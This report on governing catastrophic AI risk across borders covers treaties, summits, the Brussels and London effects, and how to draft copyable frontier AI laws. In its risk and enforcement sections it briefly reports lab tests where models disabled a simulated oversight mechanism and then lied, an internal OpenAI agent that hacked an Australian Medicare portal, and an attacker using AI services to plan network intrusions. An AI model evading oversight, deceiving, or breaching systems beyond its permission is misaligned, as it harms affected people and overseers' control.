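# Reducing catastrophic AI risk across borders: laws other countries can copy, treaties and summits

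## Why AI risk crosses borders and what governments can do about it

"Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, summarising research, answering a medical question, or operating a computer through a long chain of steps. A few companies in a few countries build these models, and people almost everywhere use them. But governments make law mainly for their own territory, so most have little say over how developers build and test the systems their citizens rely on, and little power to stop a serious failure or misuse that starts abroad.

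Catastrophic AI risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass deaths, the collapse of vital systems such as electricity or payments, or humans losing control of AI. Since 2023 governments have tried summits, national laws and a first AI treaty, but they disagree about which of these help.

### Who builds frontier AI, and where

Developers train a frontier model by running a very large amount of data through specialised chips. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, and customers can reach it over the internet. A model can therefore be trained in one country, run in a second and used in a third. Companies increasingly use these models to build agents, systems that plan and act on a computer with little supervision.

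The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars, which keeps the field small. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. Private firms produced 91% of the notable models. "Notable" is a looser label than "frontier", so frontier development is probably even more concentrated. The UN report also puts the US share of computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters at 75% and China's at 15%.

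The supply chain is even narrower, with one supplier holding 80% or more of the world market at each of three steps. Nvidia in the United States designs the leading-edge chips, TSMC in East Asia makes them, and ASML in Europe makes the machines that print the finest chip patterns.

Frontier AI is so concentrated that two governments could, in principle, cover most of it between them. The problem is harder than that suggests, because every other country depends on what those two decide. The UN panel, using figures from the UN's trade and development body, counts 118 countries that take no part in the major discussions of AI governance.

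### The main risks

Both reports came out of intergovernmental processes. The safety report grew out of the first summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025, according to the digital-policy project CADE. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel, and the panel repeatedly cites the safety report, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

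The evidence on cyberattacks is strong. In April 2026 the US developer Anthropic and other firms used new models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to search widely used software for flaws. Within weeks the models had found many previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. One, a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let a remote attacker crash a machine with two malformed packets of data. The United Nations panel also reports that the best preview models of 2026 scored 83.1% on CyberGym, a test in which an agent must reproduce known vulnerabilities in real code, up from 22.6% a year earlier. Defenders benefit too, because they can fix flaws that they find first, and the developers gave only a select group of organisations access to the models. But many hospitals and power grids are slow to patch their software.

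The risk from biological weapons is harder to judge. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice make such a weapon. But producing a pathogen also takes equipment, controlled materials and practical skill, and the UN panel cannot yet say with confidence how large the risk is. An engineered epidemic would be the clearest example of harm that crosses borders, which is a reason to act on incomplete evidence.

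Loss of control means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ends in December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for this. They also reported laboratory tests in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. By July 2026 the UN panel was warning that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that cases where they do not are accumulating. Experts disagree widely about this risk. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem in time.

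### Where one country's rules stop

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker, probably one person or a small group, broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls, devices that guard the edge of an organisation's network, in more than 55 countries. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), an account by Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes how the attacker scanned the internet for exposed login pages and tried commonly reused passwords. The attacker then used at least two commercial AI services to help write tools and plan the next moves, once giving an AI service the complete internal map of a victim's network, with working passwords, and asking for a step-by-step plan to break into more machines. Amazon's analysts rated the attacker's own skill as low to medium. The attacker usually moved on from well-defended targets.

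The victims' governments could have helped a good deal by requiring better security, because the whole campaign depended on weak passwords and exposed logins. But having victims gave them no ready way to make a foreign AI company notice the misuse and cut the customer off. The state where the attacker lived could prosecute, if it found the person and wanted to. That leaves the states with power over the AI companies. AWS named neither the companies nor the places from which they served their models, but firms in the United States and China develop almost all leading general-purpose models. The attacker therefore most likely lived in a third country and used a model from one of those two, running on servers there or somewhere else, against victims in dozens more countries. A strict rule in one provider's home state would not have been enough to stop the campaign, since the attacker was already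 using a second provider.

The damage was far from catastrophic. A more capable model would leave the legal position exactly as it was.

Some governments try to close the gap with laws that also apply to people or firms outside their territory, which is known as extraterritorial reach. The European Union's AI Act, for example, covers foreign companies that place AI systems on the EU market. Such a rule is effective when the company wants to keep selling there, but it is much harder to enforce when the harm comes from a system that nobody has put on sale.

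On 19 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was working on a request to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs the sequence from emails that the government later released. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. The company told the responsible agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing a public inbox for security tips, where staff first saw the message the next afternoon. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI safety institute (a government body that tests advanced models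 and studies their risks) learned of the breach nine days after the email. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the government's public disclosure on 24 September.

OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, but the Medicare breach still looks very much like a real-world cyberattack carried out from start to finish by a general-purpose AI system. Only months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had written that there were no reports of such an attack. Australia had no dedicated AI safety law at the time, and the incident has strengthened its government's case for passing one in 2027. Such a law could require prompt notice from foreign developers, but Australia could not easily use it to send an inspector into a Californian company before the next agent runs.

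Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download and cannot recall them after release. Users can strip out the safeguards and run the model without any company seeing what they do with it. Once copies exist in many countries, a ban in the developer's home country comes too late. A government that imposes costly rules on its own firms also faces the problem of free-riding, in which other countries benefit from its restraint without exercising any themselves.

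### From declaration to treaty

The available instruments, from least to most legal force, are declarations, voluntary commitments, technical standards, national laws and treaties. This ranking is rough, because a national law that a regulator enforces can matter far more to a company than a treaty.

A declaration is a text that governments endorse together, usually at a meeting. The best-known example on AI is the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which recognised particular safety risks at the frontier of AI. A declaration creates no legal duty, but it can commit a government politically and give officials agreed wording to build on.

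Voluntary commitments are more specific, because a company or government promises to do a particular thing. Many frontier developers now publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. A company can usually rewrite its framework when it likes. A commitment gains legal force if the company repeats it in a contract, or if a regulator can treat a broken public promise as deception under consumer law. Lawyers call declarations, codes and commitments soft law.

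Technical standards describe how to do something, such as manage risk or run a test. They are written by expert committees, including the joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Standards are voluntary unless a law, a contract or a public purchaser requires them. EU law takes a softer approach and presumes that a company following an officially recognised standard complies with the corresponding legal rule. This gives the committees that draft such standards more power than the standards' voluntary status suggests.

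A national law becomes binding once a legislature has passed it and its start date has arrived. It applies within a jurisdiction, meaning a country, state or union that can make and enforce its own law, such as California or the EU. A regulator or court can then order changes or impose fines. Lawmakers who want to single out frontier models often use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

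A treaty is a binding agreement between states, and it passes through three steps that news reports often run together:

- Signature. The state endorses the text and accepts a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to join. It does not yet have to do what the treaty requires.
- Ratification. This is the formal act by which a state that has signed a treaty becomes bound by it, usually after its parliament agrees. In the United States, the constitutional procedure for treaties requires the consent of two thirds of the senators present.
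- Entry into force. On this date the treaty itself starts to operate, often after a minimum number of ratifications. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence needs five, at least three of them from members of the Council, a European human rights organisation separate from the EU.

A state that ratifies a treaty early has to wait for enough others to ratify before it takes effect, and a state that only signs is not bound by the main duties even then. Because treaties bind states, each government normally has to write the duties into its own law before they apply to companies. Some treaties, called framework conventions, set general duties first and leave the harder, more detailed ones to later protocols.

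### Three routes, and the case against them

A government can start by drafting a national law that other countries can adopt. The most deliberate version is a model law, a text written for many legislatures to enact with small local changes. Policy diffusion is the process by which one jurisdiction's law affects what others adopt. It needs no international agreement, but the countries that matter most have no obligation to take part.

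Supporters of a binding treaty want the main AI powers to accept the same limits at the same time. Their proposal depends on whether those powers will sign, and on verification, the means by which parties check that the others comply.

Summits are less demanding than treaties. Governments and companies meet, issue nonbinding commitments, share scientific evidence and connect their AI safety institutes, hoping that shared practices will lead to firmer rules.

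Opponents doubt that global rules are wise, at least for now. They fear that governments will lock in bad rules, slow a useful technology and hold back careful countries while careless ones carry on. Bengio and colleagues, who recommend no policy, recognise part of this worry. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive proof can leave societies exposed.

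### Dates, 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park; Bletchley Declaration |
| May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit |
| August 2024 | EU AI Act enters into force |
| September 2024 | Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI opens for signature |
| January 2025 | First International AI Safety Report |
| February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris |
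| August 2025 | UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53, its frontier AI law |
| January 2026 | South Korea's AI Basic Act takes effect |
| January–February 2026 | FortiGate attacks |
| February 2026 | Second International AI Safety Report; India AI Impact Summit, New Delhi |
| 19 June 2026 | OpenAI agent breaches Medicare portal |
| 1 July 2026 | UN scientific panel's preliminary report |
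| 6–7 July 2026 | UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva |
| September 2026 | Australia discloses the Medicare breach |
| 23 November 2026 | Australia releases the Medicare breach correspondence |

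## The case for a national law that other countries copy

A legislature can pass a law on frontier AI without waiting for the United States and China to agree on a treaty, or for enough states to ratify one. Supporters believe such a law can still change what developers do abroad. A foreign company that wants to sell in the country has to follow its rules, and may find it simplest to follow them everywhere. Other legislatures can also copy a law that has already been drafted and tried.

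A national law need not hinder a treaty, since members of an AI treaty would have to pass roughly this kind of law to carry it out. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats national regulation as one of four institutions, two of which are modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Government AI safety institutes would do most of the testing, and ten countries and the EU have already linked theirs in a network.

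### Four ways a policy can spread

Political scientists were studying how laws spread between countries long before proposals to regulate frontier AI. *Introduction* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006), which opens a journal symposium on the spread of free markets and democracy, describes four mechanisms of this diffusion: coercion, competition, learning and emulation. It does not count similar laws as diffusion if countries adopt them independently, for example after the same disaster.

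Coercion means that a powerful government changes what a weaker one stands to gain or lose. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a case inside the United States. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended limiting federal AI funding for states with onerous AI rules, and an executive order that December created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. This pressure favours fewer rules, which is a problem for anyone who wants strict ones to spread. The US government has leverage over other countries too. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls to block people who are not US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. That order concerned national security rather than foreign regulation, but the government could also use access to models to bargain over other countries'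 AI laws.

Governments of similar standing that compete for the same investors or export markets watch each other's taxes and regulations, and relax their own when a rival does. Britain's AI white paper of March 2023 looks like an example. *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* (Roberts, Babuta and colleagues, 2023) describes a deliberately light approach that broke with the EU's, gave regulators no new enforcement powers and aimed partly to attract AI companies.

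Learning happens when the results of a policy elsewhere change what officials believe. In September 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a frontier AI bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a dangerous model down completely. CSIS found that the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan all left out this "kill switch" requirement. Lawmakers seem to have learned what a governor would sign, which is different from learning what prevents a catastrophe. Simmons and colleagues warn that learning doesn't guarantee that governments draw the right lesson.

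*Policy Diffusion*, Gilardi and Wasserfallen's (2017) summary of the field, describes emulation as adopting a policy because it seems the appropriate thing to have. Compute thresholds are a plausible AI example. According to CSIS, the high thresholds in US state bills were inspired by President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the idea stayed in the state bills. A legislator can copy a threshold without much evidence that it separates dangerous models from harmless ones.

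In the conclusion to a book on policy diffusion, Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons found strong support for competition and emulation, but thought that governments lack the information needed for rational learning as economics textbooks describe it. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, which covers antismoking rules in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000, reports evidence for all four mechanisms, including learning. The effect of imitating larger cities faded sooner than the others. City smoking rules are very different from national AI laws, but if the pattern holds, a country that hopes others will imitate its law has a fairly short time in which that can happen. After that, the law will need good results to persuade other countries to adopt it.

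### The Brussels Effect, applied to a frontier model

Laws can also reach other countries through companies. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, set out the standard version of this theory in *The Brussels Effect* (2020), which explains why EU rules often govern products sold far outside the EU. In Bradford's account, rules spread this way when a large market has a capable regulator and strict rules, the targets of those rules cannot move away, and companies cannot cheaply make two versions of a product. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) reworks these conditions for AI.

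Market size matters because a company will accept a costly rule if leaving the market would cost it more. The EU has about 450 million people, about six times as many as Britain, and many businesses that pay for software. A developer with training costs to recover would give up a lot of revenue by staying out.

A capable regulator has to write rules that engineers can follow, and notice when someone breaks them. For frontier models, this requires staff who can test them for dangerous capabilities. Britain does unusually well on this condition. Its AI Security Institute recently found that two OpenAI tools could beat the institute's hardest hacking test in five hours, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. But the institute is not a regulator, and it sees new models before release only because companies let it.

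The rules also have to be stricter than those elsewhere, or they add nothing abroad. The EU's rules meet this condition for now. CSIS judges that they cover more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any US state law.

The fourth condition is that companies cannot escape the rule by moving. A company can avoid a national tax by moving its money, but a rule on every model sold in the EU applies wherever the developer puts its laboratory. The developer can still withhold or delay a model. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, examined 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that 11% of the releases reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and that the figure for the UK was 7%. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of these 68 cases mainly to regulation,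 above all to data protection law. It found no publicly released model that reached either market late in the first five months of 2026.

So developers have mostly stayed, and the problem has shrunk. But the data are little help in judging the effect of a strict safety law, because the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025, and the EU could not enforce them until August 2026, after GovAI's data end.

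Whether a developer can cheaply make two versions depends on which part of its work the law regulates. Training happens once and is extremely expensive. If a law governs how the developer trains a model, guards its weights or tests it for dangerous capabilities, making a separate version for everyone else would save little and might require a second training run. Siegmann and Anderljung call this problem "early forking", a change so early in development that the company must maintain two technical systems. The finished service is much easier to vary. GovAI found that image, audio and live video features met more barriers than text, and that the web app for Claude 3 Opus reached the EU 71 days late, although software developers there could use the same model from the first day. A rule about training is therefore more likely to protect people in other countries than a rule about features or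 filters, which may change only the version sold where the rule applies.

### A forecast from 2022

In August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared and about two years before the AI Act became law, Siegmann and Anderljung published a forecast of how the draft Act might spread beyond the EU. They distinguished de facto spread, in which companies change the products they sell outside the EU regardless of local law, from de jure spread, in which other jurisdictions pass laws that resemble the EU's. They thought both were likely for parts of the Act.

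The draft placed its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, which the study estimated at 5–15% of the EU's AI market. The European Commission estimated that the duties would add 6–10% to the cost of developing such a system, and a study for the Commission put the figure as high as 17%. For some products, meeting the duties everywhere would be cheaper than keeping two versions. Siegmann and Anderljung expected de facto spread for medical devices, some software for managing workers, certain legal technology and some systems that sort people by their biometric data. They thought the duties on risk management, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity were the most likely to spread. They expected less spread for credit scoring and government uses, where markets are more regional, and thought the outright bans had only a small chance of affecting products abroad.

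The draft did not class foundation models, the broad models on which others build products, as high-risk. Siegmann and Anderljung still thought the rules might affect these models, because developers would want products built on them to comply with EU law by default. They also foresaw that lawmakers might add duties for general-purpose models, as lawmakers later did.

They described four channels for de jure spread. A government may copy the EU's text because it thinks the text is good. The EU may promote the text in international bodies, or reward its adoption through trade rules. Where companies already follow EU rules in their home country, a similar national law costs them little extra, so de facto spread can lead to de jure spread. They expected imitation mainly among countries that trade heavily with the EU, and thought it more likely in China than in the United States.

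Much of this concerned discrimination, faulty products and unfair decisions, and very little concerned catastrophic risk. Countries around the world could adopt the same rule for hiring software, for example, without making an engineered epidemic less likely.

### The London Effect and the bill that did not arrive

In December 2024 the British government was preparing a bill on frontier AI. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) drew on a meeting of experts at Oxford to argue that the bill could have a "London Effect". Few countries had regulated frontier AI, so a well-designed British law could become the model for other countries.

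The experts weighed six means of international regulation, and the paper recommends a mixture of them. Ordinary domestic duties would have some influence abroad, through the London Effect and by giving other governments an example of good practice. Britain would also regulate foreign companies directly where their systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the country. It would rely on credible safety assurances from foreign regulators where it could, but keep the power to prevent harm itself in an emergency. Because developers of open-weight models are hard to hold responsible for what others do with their work, they would get free evaluations and safety certificates as an incentive to take part.

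Caputo and colleagues also make an economic case. Most British AI firms adapt or apply models built by other companies, so rules for frontier models would put the burden on large foreign developers. British firms could then use those developers' models with less worry about safety.

Labour won the 2024 election with a promise to regulate frontier AI. It had yet to do so by July 2025, as Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) noted in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, and the bill never came. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in October 2026 that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan claimed that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, but one lawyer told Breese this was an overstatement. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, preferred to seek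 a "new global code" through Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

On 19 October the government tabled a narrower measure, an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents the change as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and stop them recurring, with detailed rules to follow. Smith (2026), in the hostile opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets it much more broadly, saying that once an energy company or data centre relied on a model, ministers could inspect and test the model's developer anywhere in the world, and penalise it for refusing. Even on that reading, the power depends on cybersecurity and falls well short of the general frontier law that Caputo and colleagues had expected.

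A month later the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps. For example, the state has no legal right to examine a model before release and no power to halt a deployment, and incident reporting is not mandatory. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a new law, saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear (Corbett, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, 2026).

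### Can a country without a leading developer set the model?

Reynolds also said that no single country could pass such a law on its own. Parliament has the power to do so, but the real worry was that developers would respond by withholding their best models. Constantin reports that officials similarly feared the AI Security Institute would lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator were created. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

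The record supports Reynolds only modestly. GovAI found that Britain has never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability. But the delays that did occur arose mostly under data protection law, and a power to block a release might provoke a stronger reaction. The fear about the institute is harder to dismiss, because a company can end voluntary access at any time without giving a reason. However, the committee argues for a legal right of access on the same grounds.

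Britain has the expertise that Bradford's conditions require but not the market, so a London Effect through companies would probably work for duties that are cheap to meet everywhere, such as publishing a safety framework. It looks much weaker for rules that force a developer to delay a model or train it differently. Roberts and colleagues made a similar point in 2023, arguing that British AI policy depended heavily on decisions made elsewhere, especially in the EU, and that the country could end up a "reluctant follower".

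Supporters answer that a law can serve as an example without a large market behind it. Ritchie and colleagues think Britain could show other democracies how to gain from AI while managing its risks. If several mid-sized countries then passed the same text, a developer could avoid it only by giving up all their markets. But the first few countries would have to act while their combined market was still small, when a threat to withhold models is most convincing. The EU does not have this difficulty, and CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, suggests that it could use trade leverage and the appeal of its market to influence even how developers release open models.

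### Could weak rules spread instead?

Countries can copy lax rules as well as strict ones. Simmons and colleagues explain how competition can undo strict rules. Countries can all regulate heavily as long as their rivals do the same. Once one of them relaxes its rules and seems to gain investment, the others have a reason to follow, even if investors are wrong about the benefit. AI laboratories and data centres are the kind of investment that governments fear losing. They also note, however, that research on whether open economies cut social spending in this way has produced decidedly mixed results.

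Another risk is that countries will copy a law because it requires so little. CSIS found that the most demanding US state bills failed, while modest ones that match what companies already do became law. Copying one of these modest laws would change very little about how anyone builds frontier AI models.

Proponents can fairly reply that a company can drop a voluntary safety framework more easily than one required by law. Rules that apply to sales also give a developer no reason to move its laboratory, and a country with no frontier developer has less investment to lose by being strict. Later laws can also be stricter than earlier ones. California and New York both considered requiring outside evaluations of frontier developers but dropped the idea from their final texts. Illinois then approved a bill that requires them.

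## How to draft an AI law for adoption abroad

Most statutes are hard to copy because they depend on things that exist only in their own country, such as a particular ministry, an older act that defines many of their terms, or a large expert regulator. A government that hopes other countries will adopt its AI law has to remove these dependencies or isolate them so that another drafter can replace them without disrupting the rest. This usually makes the law less precise or less strict.

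### How a model law works

UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, adopted the Model Law on International Commercial Arbitration in 1985 and amended it in 2006. It covers how private arbitrators settle business disputes and when courts may intervene. The model law has no legal force of its own and countries do not sign it, but more than 90 now have legislation based on it.

UNCITRAL's drafters tried to keep each country's changes small. They left a blank in one article for each country to name the court that supervises arbitrations, so the other articles mostly don't need to mention local institutions. Because countries disagreed about the form of an arbitration agreement, the 2006 version offers two alternative wordings. It also directs judges to consider the law's international origin and the need to apply it uniformly, since courts could otherwise gradually give identical texts different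 meanings. UNCITRAL publishes national court decisions to help judges interpret the law consistently.

Arbitration had two advantages that AI safety lacks. Countries compete to host arbitrations, which bring in legal fees, so a familiar law is good for business. The New York Convention of 1958 also already required its parties to enforce foreign arbitration awards. A country that adopts a strict AI law has no such treaty to support it and may expect to lose business.

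The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill of July 2026, applies the same technique to AI. It would class frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, so that injured people could sue under product liability law. The bill has a blank for the state's name and puts the compute threshold, 10^26 FLOP, in brackets so that each legislature can choose its own. "Manufacturer" keeps its existing meaning in local liability law. The bill needs no new agency because injured people and the courts would enforce it.

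The institute wrote the bill for US states, and parts of it, such as its appeal to a state's "police powers", would mean little elsewhere. Its broad reach would be a more serious problem if many legislatures adopted it. The bill applies if any one of several conditions holds, including that the developer regularly does business in the state. Read literally, it therefore covers even an injury that happened entirely in another state. If twenty legislatures passed versions of it, twenty slightly different laws could govern one injury. Complying with other regulations also doesn't by itself defeat a claim under the bill, so a developer that met another state's rules couldn't be certain of getting credit for it.

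### Deciding which models or companies to cover

A compute threshold is the easiest test to copy, because it is a single number. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that developers can also estimate their compute before training starts, so they know in advance whether the law will apply. The EU chose 10^25 FLOP, while President Biden's executive order and several US state laws use 10^26. The lower threshold covers many more models. CSIS reported that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking only three models above 10^26 and about fifteen between the two thresholds.

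A fixed threshold for training compute becomes outdated in two ways. As computing gets cheaper, the threshold covers more models that are no longer at the frontier. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that observers expected tens of models to pass the EU's threshold within months. The threshold can also miss capable models, because developers are learning to get more ability out of less training. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 if the model reasons for longer or tries many answers. None of the thresholds it examined counts that extra computation at the time of use.

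The European Commission can change the EU's 10^25 threshold, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the AI Act has no formula for doing so. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, and Yoshua Bengio supported a revision along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption of risk. By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to a change. A country that had copied 10^25 into its own statute would have a disputed number that only its parliament could change. The threshold should therefore go in an annex with a fixed review date. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) similarly propose regular reviews in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*.

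Countries that copy a computation threshold also have to count computation in the same way. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether the total should include failed training runs, or the computation used to generate artificial training data. If two states answer differently, the same threshold could cover a model in one state but not in the other. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, no existing regime has an independent technical way to check the figures that developers report. A country with no developers would therefore largely have to rely on what foreign companies report.

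A test of what a model can do is closer to what lawmakers worry about. An early version of California's vetoed SB 1047 covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained on 10^26 FLOP in 2024. That test would have aged fairly well, because an equally capable model would not have fallen outside the law just because training became cheaper. But someone has to do the testing, and Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding them made the law apply.

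Loose wording makes a capability test harder for countries to share. The Future of Life Institute's definition covers a model that can work in at least two areas of human thought and that could, without meaningful human control, cause death or severe psychological harm. This could include ordinary chatbots, and courts in different places would probably disagree about which ones. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a British proposal from a campaign group, defines superintelligence by a system's ability to damage the security of the United Kingdom by defeating or evading the country's armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. Other countries could substitute their own institutions, but the same model might then count as superintelligent in a country with weak security services and not in its neighbour. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo,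 2026) reported that the government declined to back the bill.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover developers by size. Their sample clause applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. The leading companies change more slowly than their models, so legislators can keep track of them more easily. California and New York combine a threshold of 10^26 FLOP with annual revenue of at least $500 million. Revenue is easy to find in a listed company's accounts, but a laboratory with no product may have none. *Congress moves at tech pace* gives the example of SSI, last reported to be worth $32 billion. A spending test would be more likely to cover such a company.

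For a country without AI developers of its own, company size is probably the best main test, because the list of companies that meet it is short and largely public. This test will miss a small team that cheaply builds a dangerous open-weight model, so the law also needs to let the regulator designate particular models, as the EU can. One accepted ground could be that another country's regulator has already designated the model. This discretion makes the law less predictable for developers.

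### Principles in the statute, detail in a code

A law can set a principle, such as requiring frontier systems to be "safe and secure", or a specific rule, such as prescribing the exact test each model must pass. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, explain that rules are easier to enforce and give developers more certainty, but go out of date and encourage box-ticking. They recommend starting mainly with principles, supervising developers closely, and adding rules as knowledge improves.

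This advice assumes that regulators can judge whether a company's practices are adequate even if they could not have designed them. A small country may have no one who can make that judgment. So although broad principles are the easiest part of a law to translate into another legal system, they are the hardest part for a new regulator to apply.

The EU puts its legal duties and the detailed measures for meeting them in separate documents. The AI Act imposes four broadly worded duties on providers of models with systemic risk: to evaluate the model, to assess and reduce its risks, to report serious incidents, and to maintain cybersecurity. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in the detail. Its transparency and copyright chapters cover all providers of general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter covers only providers of models with systemic risk. The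 safety chapter contains ten commitments, divided into more specific measures. For example, it requires outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the provider cannot find suitable experts. A provider that does not sign the Code has to show that it complies with the Act in some other way.

Another country could enact the four duties in a page or two and name the Code as one accepted way to meet them. A developer that already follows the Code would have little extra to do. But the drafter has to decide what happens when the EU revises the Code. If the local law refers to the Code "as amended from time to time", European officials can in effect change that law without a local vote, which some constitutions do not allow. If it refers only to the 2025 version, developers may eventually have to follow two versions at once. A sensible compromise is to let a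 minister adopt each revision by order, unless parliament objects within, say, 60 days.

The drafter must also decide how far following the Code counts as proof of compliance with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, updated in October 2026, explains that the Code does not carry the presumption of compliance that officially recognised standards do. The Commission had not yet requested such standards for general-purpose models, and the standards bodies had missed two deadlines for those on high-risk systems. A country that does not want to wait for standards could presume that a company following the Code complies unless the regulator shows otherwise. This would save the regulator work, but it would give considerable legal weight to a text that developers helped to shape.

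### Shared definitions and forms

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, revised its definition of an AI system in 2023. The definition covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention use very similar language, and the Future of Life Institute's bill repeats several phrases. ControlAI's bill bases its own definition on whether a system can adapt in ways its developers did not fully specify, and another country's lawyers would have to work out what this definition adds.

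The OECD's definition of AI is easy to borrow, but it settles little because it covers spam filters as well as frontier models. Countries disagree more about which harms matter. CSIS found that current US state bills define catastrophic risk by thresholds of 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, while the EU also counts violations of fundamental rights and harm to the environment. A model law could list the risks that most of these laws share (mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control) in an article that every country enacts unchanged, and put local additions in a separate schedule. Countries could then cooperate on the shared risks even if they disagree about the rest.

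A common reporting form already exists. In 2023 the G7, a group of large rich democracies, began the Hiroshima Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework for the code, a seven-part questionnaire on matters such as how a company identifies risks, secures its models and handles incidents. The OECD publishes the answers. A small country could require covered developers to complete the questionnaire every year and penalise false answers. However, companies write the answers about themselves and for the public, so the answers contain little about what a particular model can do.

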